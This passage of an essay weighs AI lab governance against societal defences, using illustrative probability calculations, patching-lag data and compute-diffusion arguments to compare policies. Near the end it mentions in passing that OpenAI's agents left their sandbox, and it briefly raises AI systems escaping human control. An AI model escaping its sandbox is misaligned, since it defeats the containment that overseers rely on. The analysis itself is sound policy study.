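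However, users are slow to install published fixes. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* cites a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, in which the median time to fully patch a known exploited flaw was 43 days in 2025, up from 32. That is over a third of a four-month lag.

Assuming a constant halving time also underestimates how many systems stay vulnerable for a long time. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35 percent of affected systems were still open to such flaws 28 days after the American government listed the flaws as exploited. If repairs had continued at that pace, only about 1 percent would have been open after four months, but about 9 percent had no prospect of repair soon.

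The weaknesses that remain may also be worse than average. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that teams tend to fix the easy ones first and leave flaws in a system's basic design, which are often more useful to attackers. Sistany concedes that some flaws valuable to attackers are easy to fix. Still, the remaining 40 percent of weaknesses could easily account for more than 40 percent of the harm.

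### An example inside the lab

For decisions inside a lab, it is easier to start from the chance that governance changes the outcome. Suppose that at some point the leading lab must decide whether to let a poorly understood model run its research. Governing one particular lab matters only if that lab is the leader at that moment, governance changes what it decides, and no other lab soon undoes the change by taking the same risk. With illustrative chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5:

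0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percent

If the reckless choice would add ten percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, governing this lab lowers the risk by 0.3 points. That reduction could be very valuable if the catastrophe is bad enough, but a single grant achieves only part of it. If governance had a 0.20 chance of changing the decision and a grant raised that chance to 0.22, the result would rise from 3 to 3.3 percent.

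Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs differ mainly in how uncertain they are. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies over a guessed range and the others stay at their original values.

| Input | Low to high | Result |
|---|---|---|
| This lab leads at the critical moment | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1% to 5% |
| Governance changes its decision | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.3% to 7.5% |
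| No substitute undoes the change | 0.25 to 0.9 | 1.5% to 5.4% |

The estimate depends most on how much governance affects the decision. The range for this input is wide because the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a board decision within days in 2023, but its safety committee has since obtained two delays. This input is also the smallest of the original inputs, so adding a percentage point to it raises the result more than adding one to any other. Ten more points would raise the result to 4.5 percent, compared with 4 percent for ten more points on the chance of leading.

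Multiplying averages can mislead, because a lab with a rival close behind is less likely to hold back and more likely to be replaced if it does. Suppose this lab has a long lead in half the cases where it leads, and in those cases governance changes the decision 35 percent of the time and the change survives 80 percent of the time. In the other half, the figures are 5 and 20 percent. The averages are still 20 and 50 percent, but the result is about 4.4 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the cases with a long lead.

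The product is too low for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because each lab adds to the total risk, whether or not it is ahead. For such accidents, one can multiply the chance of one happening by the chance that governance prevents it.

### What happens as the lag shrinks to zero

Even as AI gets cheaper to build, open models won't necessarily catch up and eliminate these benefits, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Chips improve and algorithms need fewer computations, so a developer gets more for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

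Cheaper training lets more people afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives anyone who keeps spending the same amount a better model, which they call the performance effect. If a dangerous ability requires a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender has a more capable model and may have found another dangerous ability. Leaders can widen their advantage by spending more or by keeping their best methods secret.

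The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves performance on that task. Even then, a rich company can run more copies of its model than a poor one, which helps if it uses them for defence. The analysis mostly assumes developers train their own models, but Pilz and colleagues note that a leader who publishes a model's weights lets everyone else avoid the cost of training it.

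In the misuse example, cutting the lag from four months to one reduces the share of harm avoided from 60 to 21 percent, and eliminating the lag reduces it to zero. The effect on the rest of the calculation depends on why the lag vanished. If hacking ability had reached a ceiling, closed labs could still be the first to develop the next dangerous capability. If open-weight developers had reached the frontier, new dangerous capabilities might first appear in models that anyone could download, and defenders would get no warning. More developers could also take the lead. If the chance that a given closed lab leads fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the 3 percent would fall to 1 percent, but governing the leaders of the open-weight developers would become more valuable.

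Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Keeping a fixed ability from terrorists gets harder every year as that ability gets cheaper. Overseeing whoever trains the most powerful model stays feasible for longer, because that still takes an enormous data centre. Toner says her case for adapting to the spread of AI covers only misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

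### Errors that change the answer

The most common mistake is to use one lag for every outcome. In the misuse example, using Epoch AI's four-month lag for general ability leaves 40 percent of weaknesses remaining, while using its lag for hacking, about six and a half months, leaves 22 percent. Neither figure applies to an accident during training.

People also count delayed harm as prevented harm. If a lab withholds a model for four months and its supporters claim credit for all 433 units of harm, they overstate the benefit by about two-thirds, even if defenders use the time well.

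Treating a commitment as certain to bind is a bigger error. In the inside-the-lab example, this means replacing the 0.2 with 1, which raises the result from 3 to 15 percent. If a promise lapses when a competitor catches up, its probability of binding is particularly low when the race is close.

The opposite error is to assume that open models would arrive on the same date whatever the closed labs did. Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for Progress, cite an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to America's lead over China. That may be too high, but if withholding a model delayed its open equivalent by even two months, from four months to six, the share of weaknesses remaining would fall from 40 to 25 percent.

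### Where an extra dollar or hour would do most

Work on one lab's governance is most useful for decisions that only that lab makes. Relatively few people are involved, so a small grant to evaluators or lawyers could have a noticeable effect. But the money is largely wasted if the lab has fallen behind by the time it makes those decisions.

Rules for all developers avoid that gamble. Suppose a law raised the chance that it covers the leading lab to 0.8, and the chance that no substitute undoes a good decision to 0.7. If governance still changed the decision 20 percent of the time, the result would rise from 3 to about 11 percent. A campaign for such a law would need a better than one-in-three chance of success to add as much as all of one lab's governance. These numbers are illustrative too, and a weak law would do less.

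The case for common rules is strongest where some labs voluntarily take more care than others. An article in Lawfare argues that other Western developers can't be relied on to match the precautions Anthropic took with Mythos Preview. Another Lawfare article calls for governments to have a standard way of evaluating open models. Such evaluations would cover a danger that no closed lab's board can control, though testing a foreign model doesn't stop its release.

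Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to have at least $84 million a year, and they think its job should include placing staff inside the labs. They also support federal bills that would require companies to report serious incidents involving models used only internally. An extra hour of work might do the most good on technology for checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it, so one more full-time researcher would enlarge the field by about 2 percent.

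For misuse of software, defences look like the better investment. At the slower repair rate from Anthropic's figures, a halving every 8.5 months, restricted release with a four-month lag leaves 885 units of harm. Doubling the lag to eight months would reduce that to 639, while doubling the speed of repair would reduce it to 319, because faster repair keeps helping after the open model arrives. Lengthening the lag would have to cost much less than speeding up repair to be the better choice, and it does nothing about attackers who already have a substitute.

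Society will build some defences anyway, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that building enough of them will take deliberate effort and considerable investment. In biology, for example, Fist and colleagues recommend $80 million a year for an early-warning system that tests waste water and samples from travellers and patients for new pathogens. Pilz and colleagues think governments may also have to restrict the most dangerous abilities, because attackers probably have the advantage in biology.

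Spending on defences would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their sandbox, and a better board at OpenAI won't keep a hospital's software up to date. Because defences and better governance reduce different harms, a funder has to decide which harm to reduce before comparing their costs.

The answers also depend heavily on the inputs. Commey tested four release policies, from controlled access to publishing the weights with few restrictions, on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of cases when the assumptions stayed within narrow ranges and in 32 percent when the ranges were wide. Commey says nobody has measured how long skilled attackers need to obtain a substitute or how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Labs that run restricted releases could publish much of the information on defenders, showing separately when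 defenders reported each flaw and when users had installed the fix.
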